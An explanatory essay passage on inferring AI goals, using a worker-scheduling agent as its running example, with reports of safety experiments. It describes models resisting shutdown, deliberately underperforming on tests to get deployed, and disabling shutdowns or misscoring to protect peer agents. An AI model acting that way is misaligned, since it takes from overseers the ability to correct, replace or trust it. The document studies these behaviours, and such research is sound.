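Boudry and Friederich think competition between companies needn't change this. Flying became safer during decades of competition between airlines because passengers and regulators cared about safety. Hendrycks could answer that a selfish AI might behave well during selection to avoid being discarded. Boudry and Friederich point out that this answer assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

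In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. They are less confident that breeding will keep AI under control. Boudry reports their objections that many different people copy and modify AI systems, and that users may select for engagement even if developers select for docility. He replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Cigarettes became addictive because tobacco companies wanted profits, and he thinks calling the cigarettes selfish would add nothing to that explanation.

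This reply is right about motives, but it shouldn't reassure an employer. Copying the most successful versions of a system can reward influence on people, as it did on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. If the developer keeps the versions of the coaching system with the most renewals, those that create dependence will survive, because employers whose workers learn to plan will cancel. Nobody has to intend this. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that breeders who knew nothing of genetics sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Selection by humans can produce software as hard to remove as a selfish system would be, even if no version has a goal of staying in use.

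Their argument also does not address instrumental convergence, as they acknowledge. Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will value survival for its own sake, whereas under instrumental convergence even a docile system has a reason to survive if surviving helps it do its job. In his later essay, Boudry dismisses convergence as weak and speculative, arguing that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about its own removal and no move that could prevent it, so it is poor evidence about an agent that reads the employer's email and learns that its contract is under review.

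### Is there a self to serve?

To judge whether a language-model agent serves itself, we first need to know whether "itself" refers to its parameters, its persona or its thread of memory. If the employer moves the agent's notes on the worker to a newer model, the thread of memory continues but the old parameters are no longer used. An agent that encouraged the move would be preserving its memory at the expense of its parameters.

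There is also the question of whether anything can be good or bad for such an agent. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that it can. They are concerned with language agents like Park and colleagues' simulated characters. One version of their argument runs as follows:

1. Language agents have desires.
2. Getting what one desires is good for the one who desires it.
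3. Anything that can possess at least one such good can have wellbeing.
4. So language agents can have wellbeing.

Most leading theories of desire imply the first premise, but it may attribute desires to too many things. If a pattern of suitable behaviour is enough, then a character in a carefully planned novel has desires, and so does Microsoft. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with the example of a marionette. Its movements may be lifelike, but each one happens because of the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that nothing controlled in this way has desires of its own, which rules out the character and the company. A coaching agent would be a marionette if a manager dictated every message. An employer who only asks for higher output doesn't think about each message in advance, so that agent isn't a marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place simpler systems, such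 as self-driving cars, much further from human beings, and the far-sighted learner is presumably one of these.

The second premise is the *desire-satisfaction theory* of wellbeing. Its main rival, *hedonism*, holds that only pleasure and pain matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, language agents probably lack it. But on another theory they discuss, pleasure is the representation of a net increase in desire satisfaction, and a developer could add something like that to an agent.

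Even Chris Heathwood, a desire theorist, counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us, which excludes compulsions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses that action by reasoning towards its basic goals. That could cover the coaching agent's decision to book a training day, but not obviously its basic goal of higher output, which came from the employer's prompt rather than the agent's reasoning.

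Critics of the third premise say that only conscious beings can have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask us to imagine a being that acts exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then to give it one constant experience of a blank white field. This seems to make no difference to how well its life goes, so they doubt that consciousness is what it was missing. They add that a person's desires can be satisfied during dreamless sleep, and that the person might say on waking that life had improved. A critic can accept both examples, because the white field has nothing to do with what the being wants, and the sleeper wakes up to enjoy the result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have settled the matter, but they think the probability that such systems have wellbeing is high enough to justify great caution about harming them.

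A scheduler could pursue its own continuation even if nothing were good or bad for it. An agent could also have wellbeing without having any goal concerning itself. If its only desire were for this worker to produce more, then on the desire-satisfaction theory it would be better off whenever output rose. If the employer replaced it with better software and output rose, its desire would be satisfied after it had stopped running. Whether that would be good for the agent is a version of the old question of whether anything that happens after a person's death can benefit them.

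## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals

Whom the scheduling and coaching system serves depends on what its choices respond to, but the employer sees only the choices. Even a complete record of a year's shifts, breaks and training days leaves the system's goal *underdetermined*, meaning that several goals fit the evidence equally well. More observation can reduce this ambiguity but not eliminate it.

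### Inferring a reward from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy, or a record of someone's choices, and looks for a reward that those choices would maximise, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. Researchers developed the inverse method mainly to learn what people want by watching them, but an employer could apply it to software. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods in 2000. As Armstrong and Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), early methods picked the reward under which the observed policy outperformed other policies by the largest margin.

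These methods needed a rule for picking a reward because more than one can fit the same behaviour, a problem that goes back to Ng and Russell's paper. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all choices equally good. Different non-trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour. Suppose the record shows that the system books the training day when three weeks remain afterwards and assigns the extra shift when only one remains. A reward based on logged output explains both choices with any discount factor above about 0.65. If the system also books training when two weeks remain, this explanation requires a discount factor above about 0.76. But the short-sighted learner, with its bonus for training days, would make all three choices too.

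In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh separated two kinds of ambiguity in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The first is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second arises because the observer has watched the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh showed that the observer can remove it by watching the agent act optimally in a class of environments that together cover every way actions could lead to new states.

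Control over the environment helps an observer infer a system's goals. Suppose a week can end with an inflated log (12 entries but 5 units of useful work), an honest log (10 of each) or an empty one (0 of each). The observer offers the system a choice between the inflated log for certain and a gamble that gives the honest log with probability p and the empty one otherwise. A system that maximises entries always refuses the gamble, because 12 is more than 10p. A system that maximises useful work accepts it when p is above 50%, because 10p is more than 5. By varying the outcomes and odds, the observer can work out how much the system values each outcome compared with the others.

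Most earlier research had used data from one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. But the result needs strong assumptions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*: the agent can observe everything relevant, it maximises utility perfectly, it generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design environments and test the agent in them. They think these are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

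The far-sighted learner doesn't fit them either. Its 1,300 situations include no gambles between logs, so its response to a gamble might show nothing about what it pursues in an ordinary week. The developer could train it on gambles, but would then be studying a different policy.

### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann identify another ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be making mistakes and can remain however many environments the observer tries. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into choices. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or incompetent. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

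Without assumptions about the planner, any reward is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Each of these pairs predicts exactly the same schedules:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Logged output | Chooses whatever brings the most reward |
| Minus logged output | Chooses whatever brings the least reward |
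| 1 for the choice the system in fact makes, 0 for any other | Chooses the highest immediate reward |
| 0 for everything | Makes the same choices whatever the reward |

Preferring the simplest explanation is the natural response, as it was to the earlier objection that any behaviour maximises something, but it gives the sensible explanation only a very small advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the second pair in the table is about as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The third takes only a few more lines than the first. It doesn't need a separate entry for each of the 1,300 situations, because a programmer could write the program that maximises output, run it, and give a reward of 1 to whatever it chose.

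For human behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe our biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Their formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because for any explanation, someone could invent a language in which it was the shortest.

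An employer who only wants to predict next week's schedule doesn't need to know which pair of goal and planner is correct, since the rival pairs all predict the same schedule. Their predictions differ when someone changes the planner. If the developer gave the system a better search procedure, output would rise if the system's goal was high output, but fall if its goal was low output and it had been failing to achieve it.

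Nobody would seriously suspect the scheduler of wanting low output, but the same ambiguity affects reasonable suspicions. A system that makes the worker dependent might be trying to get its contract renewed, or trying to serve the employer's interests while wrongly believing that teaching doesn't work. Better evidence about teaching would correct the system's behaviour only in the second case.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that do not come from the observations. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's motives. With some software, the developer can rely on knowledge of the code instead. A programmer wrote the step in which the far-sighted learner picks the action with the highest stored value, so the developer knows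 that it isn't choosing the actions it values least, though the stored values may be wrong. A language model's developer can't know this in the same way, because nobody wrote the corresponding step.

### A score for goal-directedness

Instead of asking which goal a system has, an observer can ask how well a particular goal explains what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals when they help us predict behaviour into a number, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. The calculation has four steps:

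1. Write down a utility function for the suspected goal.
2. For each level of success the system could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it pursues the goal.
3. Choose the level of success whose policy best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract how well pure chance predicts them.

"Entropy" in the name is a measure of randomness. For a single choice, the policies in step 2 have the form

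P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′))

where U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β measures competence. If β is 0, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose the system repeatedly chooses between a training day and an extra shift in a situation where the training day is better for output. It picks the training day 90% of the time. If the better action is worth 1 and the worse one 0, a β of about 2.2 predicts exactly this rate. The average logarithm of the predicted probability, in base 2, is then

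0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47

Tossing a coin gives log₂(0.5) = −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits per choice. A system that always picked the better action would score 1 bit, and one that picked it half the time would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, which scores about 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms they use).

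The score measures how strongly the choices count as evidence against the system acting at random. A sequence of nine good choices and one bad one is about 40 times as probable if the system pursues output with 90% accuracy than if it tosses a coin. A year of 52 choices with the same share of good ones gives about 27.6 bits of evidence. A longer record therefore raises the score even if the system is no more single-minded, so an observer can't directly compare totals from records of different lengths.

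The score also doesn't depend on the units of the goal. If the better action were worth 10 instead of 1, a β of 0.22 would give the same predictions and the same 0.53 bits.

### What the score leaves open

A second goal that ranks the two actions the same way gets the same score. If training days lead to more useful work as well as more log entries, both goals score 0.53 bits. So does the goal of keeping the contract, if employers renew software that raises output. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the system serves the employer, the developer or itself.

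Even the opposite goal scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β makes the formula favour the worse action. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a system that reliably avoids an outcome isn't behaving randomly towards it. They note that an observer who wants to tell pursuit from avoidance can give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

A system's mistakes can sometimes distinguish between goals that favour the same actions. The formula assumes that a system makes fewer errors when more is at stake. Suppose one decision matters three times as much as another for useful work, while both matter equally for log entries. If the system gets the first decision right 96.4% of the time and the second 75%, useful work scores about 0.97 bits over the two decisions and log entries about 0.82. But if the errors have another cause, such as consistently misjudging tiredness,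 the comparison could favour the wrong goal.

The score can also fail to distinguish final from instrumental goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to an outcome only through some intermediate condition, the system scores at least as high for the condition as for the outcome. Suppose this week's decision is connected to output in later weeks only through the worker's skill and tiredness at the end of this week. A system that cares only about later output will then score at least as high for the worker's skill and tiredness as for that output, so it might look as if it cares about the worker.

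The observer also has to choose which outcomes to test. Any system with a fixed rule gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, which is the emptiness objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring systems on what happens in the world rather than on their actions. A low score still doesn't prove that a system lacks goals, because the observer may not have thought of the right one.

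When the observer has no specific goal in mind, an algorithm can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the score for a specified goal in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often. When they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score for reaching it also fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search still found a high score because the agent headed for the nearest squares in the area, and a narrower goal described this well. Likewise, a scheduler that always met an easy target, such as one logged task a day, would give little evidence that it was trying to meet it.

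These calculations require the observer to run other policies in the same environment and see what happens. A developer with a simulated worker can do this, but an employer who has only last year's records can't.

### Telling ability from effort

A system may do badly at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

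(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random schedules yield 6 units of output a week and a language-model agent's schedules yield 7.5. If separate tests show that the agent can judge tiredness and plan training well enough to reach 9, it scores 0.5, because it achieved 1.5 of the 3 units of improvement it was capable of. If the tests show that 7.5 is the best it could do, it scores 1, although the worker's output is the same.

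Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models moved simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers to make the shorter tower as tall as possible. A third was to build those two towers while some of the models' actions failed at random and irrelevant text interrupted them. The last combined measuring, planning and building.

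The researchers also tested each ability separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it used its abilities as well as it had in the separate tests.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro once wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor arrangement. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

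The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and their ranking broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These results depend on the assumption that a model tries at least as hard on the small tests as on the full task. If it doesn't, the tests underestimate its ability and the score comes out too high. Poor results could also come from difficulty combining skills. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, though on some they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Checks on the Gemini models suggested that longer conversations weren't the main cause of the drop. All the tasks involved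 blocks, and developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would manage a worker.

The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score can therefore mean that a system is pursuing something else, or that it isn't pursuing much at all. A high score doesn't rule out other goals. An agent that wanted its contract renewed might use all its abilities to raise output because the employer checked output.

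### Predicting behaviour in new situations

One reason to attribute a goal to a system is to predict what it will do when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this can succeed under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about what each action leads to are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

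An AI's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and the AI knows this as well as how the results vary with blood pressure. It then starts treating patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different models of how the treatments work fit everything observed so far. In one, B will work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%; in the other, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

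Patients whose blood pressure was already at that level may have differed from the rest in other ways. The AI could attribute their results to their blood pressure or to those differences, and its past choices would be the same either way.

An observer can still use past behaviour to rule out some choices. Suppose the employer moves the worker permanently to home working, and the system's only aim is for the worker to meet a weekly target. In the simplest version of Bellot and colleagues' condition, the observer adds two percentages from the system's past. The first is how often the worker was at home *and* met the target after a training day. The second is how often the worker was at home *and* missed it after an extra shift. If the total exceeds 100%, the system won't choose the shift. Figures of 80% and 40% add up to 120%, which rules the shift out. But if the worker had been at home in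 only 40% of weeks, neither figure could exceed 40%, so the total could be no more than 80% and the observer couldn't rule out either action.

Observing the agent in more environments makes the predictions tighter. But if the agent learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, then no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. For example, if the system were told only that "the worker's circumstances are different now", an observer could make no guaranteed predictions about what it would do.

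Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for what the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour again rules nothing out. If the observer knows they are closely related, past behaviour provides some information. In the medical example, if the AI's proxy indicated health at least 90% of the time when the real measure did, the limits on its preferences would be only somewhat looser than before.

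If the system starts assigning extra shifts after the move to home working, the employer can't conclude that it never aimed for long-run output, because it may only have come to believe that training doesn't work at home.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. Several of their arguments adapt MacDermott and colleagues' example of the mouse and the cheese.

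Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese but there isn't any. Every path is then equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. The same problem arises if a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a score based on behaviour can miss a goal in such cases, so failing to detect a goal isn't a reason to doubt that it exists. If every available schedule would lead to the same output from a worker, the developer can test the system with a simulated worker for whom the choice matters.

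The argument from granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Each description can be made endlessly more specific, and many of them may fit the behaviour seen so far. The scheduler's goal might likewise be output, this worker's output, or output logged before the manager's monthly review. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can define goals precisely enough to tell such descriptions apart outside toy examples.

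They also object that the standard models contain only one agent. If two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or might have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The scheduler faces a version of this problem because the worker adapts too. A worker who notices that finishing early leads to extra shifts may log tasks late, and the system may learn to respond.

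Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the scores as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the scores in suitable settings. But they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

### Comparing named goals

Much of this criticism no longer applies if the employer asks a narrower question, such as whether log entries or useful work better explains what the system does. Suppose the system makes 52 choices between two actions. In 40 of them, the action that produces more log entries also produces more useful work, while in the other 12 it produces less. Throughout the year, the system picks the action that produces more entries 90% of the time. Assume for simplicity that every choice matters equally for both goals.

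| Goal | Share of choices that fit it | Score for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 90% | 27.6 bits |
| Useful work | 71.5% | 7.2 bits |

The comparison shows that the system pursues useful work mainly when that work also produces more entries. By itself, a score of 7.2 bits would suggest that the system pursues useful work, without revealing this condition. The two goals would have had identical scores without the 12 conflicts.

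The employer can draw this conclusion without a perfectly precise description of the goal, so granularity is less of a problem. But a third goal, such as "entries logged before the monthly review", might explain the choices better than either of the two the employer named, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Situations like the missing cheese don't affect the comparison, because they favour neither goal. The employer still has to know which action would have led to more useful work, and this may depend on how the worker would have responded.

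The comparison also cannot distinguish a different goal from a mistaken belief. A system that aimed at useful work, but believed that log entries measured it accurately, would make the same choices in all 52 weeks as a system that aimed at log entries. The employer would call the first system misinformed and the second misaligned. To tell them apart, the employer would have to show the system that the log was wrong and see whether its choices changed.

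## Tests that change the situation to separate rival goals

An *intervention test* changes the situation so that rival goals predict different behaviour. One such test is to show the scheduling and coaching system that its log is wrong. A system that aims at useful work should then stop relying on the log, while one that aims at log entries should carry on as before. In the year of 52 weekly choices, the two goals favoured different actions only 12 times, but an experimenter can make them differ every week.

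### Disturbing a quantity

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, gave this idea a general form. The theory holds that people and animals act to keep certain things they perceive at certain values. In his *test of the controlled variable*, an experimenter guesses which variable a system is controlling and then disturbs that variable. The system's actions should cancel most of the disturbance's effect if the guess is right, and none of it if the guess is wrong.

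Powers demonstrated this with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot on a whiteboard, while a demonstrator pulls the other end in different directions. To an onlooker, the volunteer might seem to be mirroring the demonstrator's hand. The onlooker can test this by pushing the knot sideways while the demonstrator's hand stays still. The volunteer will move to bring the knot back, whereas someone who was only mirroring the demonstrator would keep still.

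The test can reveal a goal that a record of behaviour may not show. The Psychologist explains that the theory predicts no reliable statistical relationship between a quantity that a system controls well and what the system does. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20°C all winter, so the recorded temperature is the same whether the heating ran for two hours or ten. The heating ran longer when it was cold outside, so someone might conclude that it was responding to the weather. Opening a window on a mild day would show that it responds to the room's temperature, because the heating would run more even though the weather hadn't changed.

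Suppose the employer stops logging phone calls, so the worker's logged output falls from 10 entries a week to 7 while useful work stays at 10 units. A system that pursues log entries would move the worker from calls to tasks that are still logged, which might raise the count to 9 entries but cut useful work to 6 units. A system that pursues useful work, and can observe it some other way, would keep the worker on calls and accept the lower count.

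However, a system that gets information only from the log can't defend useful work, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about its goal. A system may also defend something only as a means to its goal. For example, a system that pursues output will restore a tired worker's rest. To rule this out, the experimenter can repeat the disturbance when the worker is about to leave and rest no longer raises output.

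### Four interventions on the worker system

Suppose the system is a language-model agent that reads the log and the employer's messages, and can advise on which software to buy. The table shows the behaviour to expect under each of four possible goals when the employer changes the situation.

| Goal | The employer now wants quality, not quantity | The log stops tracking useful work | The employer clarifies an ambiguous order | A better replacement becomes available |
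|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer wants | Changes its schedules | Stops relying on the log | Follows the clarified order | Recommends it |
| A high count in the log | Carries on | Follows the log | Carries on | Recommends it if it would log more |
| The order, as the agent reads it | Changes only if the order does | Depends on the wording | Changes to fit the new wording | Depends on the wording |
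| Its own continued use | Changes if renewal depends on quality | Follows whatever the employer checks | Complies unless this puts its use at risk | Argues against it |

An agent that wants to stay in use will often behave like a loyal one, because employers renew software that does what they ask. It would start prioritising quality when the employer did, and it would stop relying on a misleading log if the employer checked the worker's real output. Of the four interventions, only the offer of a better replacement reliably puts its goal in conflict with the employer's.

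Of the four interventions, only the change to the log can affect the far-sighted learner. It has no input for announcements and no action that affects a purchase, so it would behave the same way under the other three whatever its goal.

The replacement test also distinguishes an agent that preserves itself as a means to another goal from one that does so as an end. As in the case built on Thornley's theorem, an agent that pursues only output should accept being replaced by a product that would raise the worker's output from 10 units a week to 12. If the agent recommends keeping itself, it may want to stay in use, but it may also distrust the seller's figures or expect the change to disrupt the worker.

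The employer can check for these other reasons by asking the agent to choose between two products unrelated to it, with the same figures and switching costs. If the agent recommends the 12-unit product 90% of the time when the current product is unrelated to it, but 30% of the time when the current product is the agent itself, doubts about sellers don't explain the difference. The employer should also watch what the agent does after a decision to replace it, since a model can learn to give advice that doesn't favour itself without learning to act on that advice.

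Researchers at Sapienza University of Rome have run a similar test. According to Intelligibberish's *23 AI Models Were Asked to Replace Themselves. Most Refused* (2026), they avoided direct questions about survival because safety training has taught models to say they don't mind. Smith's *Grok-4 Shows 77.7% Self-Preservation Bias in AI Deception Study*, which appears to describe the same research, reports a bias of 77.7% for Grok-4 and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smith's article is AI-generated, so its figures deserve little weight. If they are right, they count against the idea that any capable model will favour itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is capable and hardly did.

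### The shutdown experiments

The best-known intervention test is the shutdown experiment mentioned earlier. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it warned them that the next use of the command would shut them down. In Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

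A model that shuts down can't finish the problems, so resistance could come from a desire to survive, a desire to finish the task, or confusion about which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes changes that made the resistance disappear, which help to separate these explanations. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

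| What the model knew | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| The next request would shut it down | 7% |
| It also had advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| It also knew that shutdown took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| It also knew that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

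In the first four versions, a run counted as compliance only if the model asked for the next problem straight away. If the model looked at a file first and then complied, the run counted as a failure, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The researchers also ran the last three versions about 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, and both models always complied.

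The last row is the best evidence that Gemini's goal was to finish its task, because Gemini showed no sign of a preference for running after the task was over. The fourth row resembles a replacement test but is weaker, because the researchers didn't say that the newer model would be better at the maths problems, and they had ordered Gemini to comply. A model with a mild preference for survival might still obey such an order, and Google DeepMind accepts that the results don't rule out such a preference.

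Palisade then clarified its own instructions, with less success. Thorstad reports that a request to comply in the user's message cut resistance to shutdown to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when Palisade wrote that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

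Where the instruction appeared also mattered. According to News Ghana, Grok 4's rate rose from a baseline of 92.6% to 97% when Palisade put the order to comply in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that usually carry more authority than a user's message. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade thinks ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up and found them less effective than its own wording, which explains part of the disagreement between the two teams.

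The rate moved between 2% and 97% depending on the wording and position of one instruction, so a strong goal of staying in operation probably doesn't explain it. But if the cause were confusion about priorities, the rate should have fallen when the order came with more authority, and in Grok 4 it didn't. Futurism reports that Palisade's researchers suspect the cause is training, which may teach models to complete tasks at the expense of following instructions carefully. If that is right, Grok 4 had a goal of its own in the independent sense, because the goal persisted when its instructions changed, though it was a goal about maths problems rather than about Grok 4 itself. Thorstad adds that the problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models, in a single study of a single task.

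One commenter on Google DeepMind's post thinks "ambiguity" is the wrong diagnosis. The commenter argues that the models did reason that they couldn't finish the problems if they were switched off, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that a clear order outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write such an order for every harmful means that a capable system might think of. Someone replying in the same thread distinguishes resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the current task from a general tendency, acquired in training, to keep running when given the choice. The experiments give evidence of resistance to interruption, and the replier sees no reason to assume the general tendency as well.

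This dispute matters to an employer because managing a worker is never finished. Gemini complied without difficulty once it had submitted its answers, but an agent told to raise output over the year has unfinished work until December. If the agent resists interruption so that it can finish its task, it will resist whenever the employer tries to remove it, and the employer will need to have said clearly beforehand which instruction takes priority.

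### What a clarification changes

Clarifying an order can also reveal a simpler explanation for behaviour that looks more calculated. Gerson and Aditya's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* describes a test in which models learned from a document that they wouldn't be deployed if they scored above 50% in arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%. The models appeared to be failing on purpose to be deployed.

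Gerson and Aditya noticed that the instructions also contained a sentence about the testers wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed. A model could reasonably take this as a request for a score that would allow deployment. When they removed the sentence, lengthened the document and marked the passage about consequences as not meant for models, R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. In a second version, they instead moved that passage into a changelog at the end of the document, with a note that it had been removed from models' view but the policies still applied. R1's rate then fell to 4.2%, close to its ordinary rate of error. Such changes cut o3's rate to 0%. Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the low scores.

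That conclusion is slightly too strong, because their changes also made the threat to deployment less prominent. A model that cared a little about being deployed might have stopped acting on that concern for this reason. *Why Did My Model Do That* describes changing the prompt or the environment as the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a model's motive, but warns that it can be hard to know what else the change affected. It recommends checking whether methods that would go wrong in different ways agree.

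The order to "support the worker" could cause the same problem, because an agent might take it to mean constant help. Suppose the employer replaces it with "teach the worker to plan alone, even if we then stop using you", and the agent starts teaching. The agent may have misread the first order, or it may have noticed that the employer is now watching for dependence and decided that teaching is the safest way to keep the contract. A cleaner test would make the two changes separately, first clarifying the order and later mentioning the contract.

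### When the shutdown threatens another agent

In some newer experiments, the AI facing shutdown is a different one from the AI being tested. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had an ordinary job that put another agent at risk. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes two of these jobs: scoring the other agent's work when an honest score would lead to its shutdown, and managing files on a server that held the agent. The model had information about how its past dealings with the agent had gone, but nobody asked it to protect the agent.

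All eight models sometimes protected other agents, against their instructions. They did this more often for cooperative agents, but also for uncooperative ones. In the most extreme case, reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials with an agent it had worked well with.

These results are harder to attribute to a conflict with an urgent task. Fortune reports that a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals, and that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. Song, a researcher on the peer study, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

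The presence of another agent also changed how models responded to threats to themselves. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compares models facing their own shutdown with and without information about a peer. With that information, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A settled preference for staying in operation should have appeared in both conditions. The low rates without a peer suggest that something about the social situation produced most of the behaviour.

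Potter and colleagues don't claim to know why models protect their peers. "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," Yujin Potter wrote on X, as Anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports. In Fortune (2026), the researchers mention two possible explanations, a general aversion to harming other agents and something resembling solidarity among AIs. Models might also have picked up from human writing the habit of protecting others.

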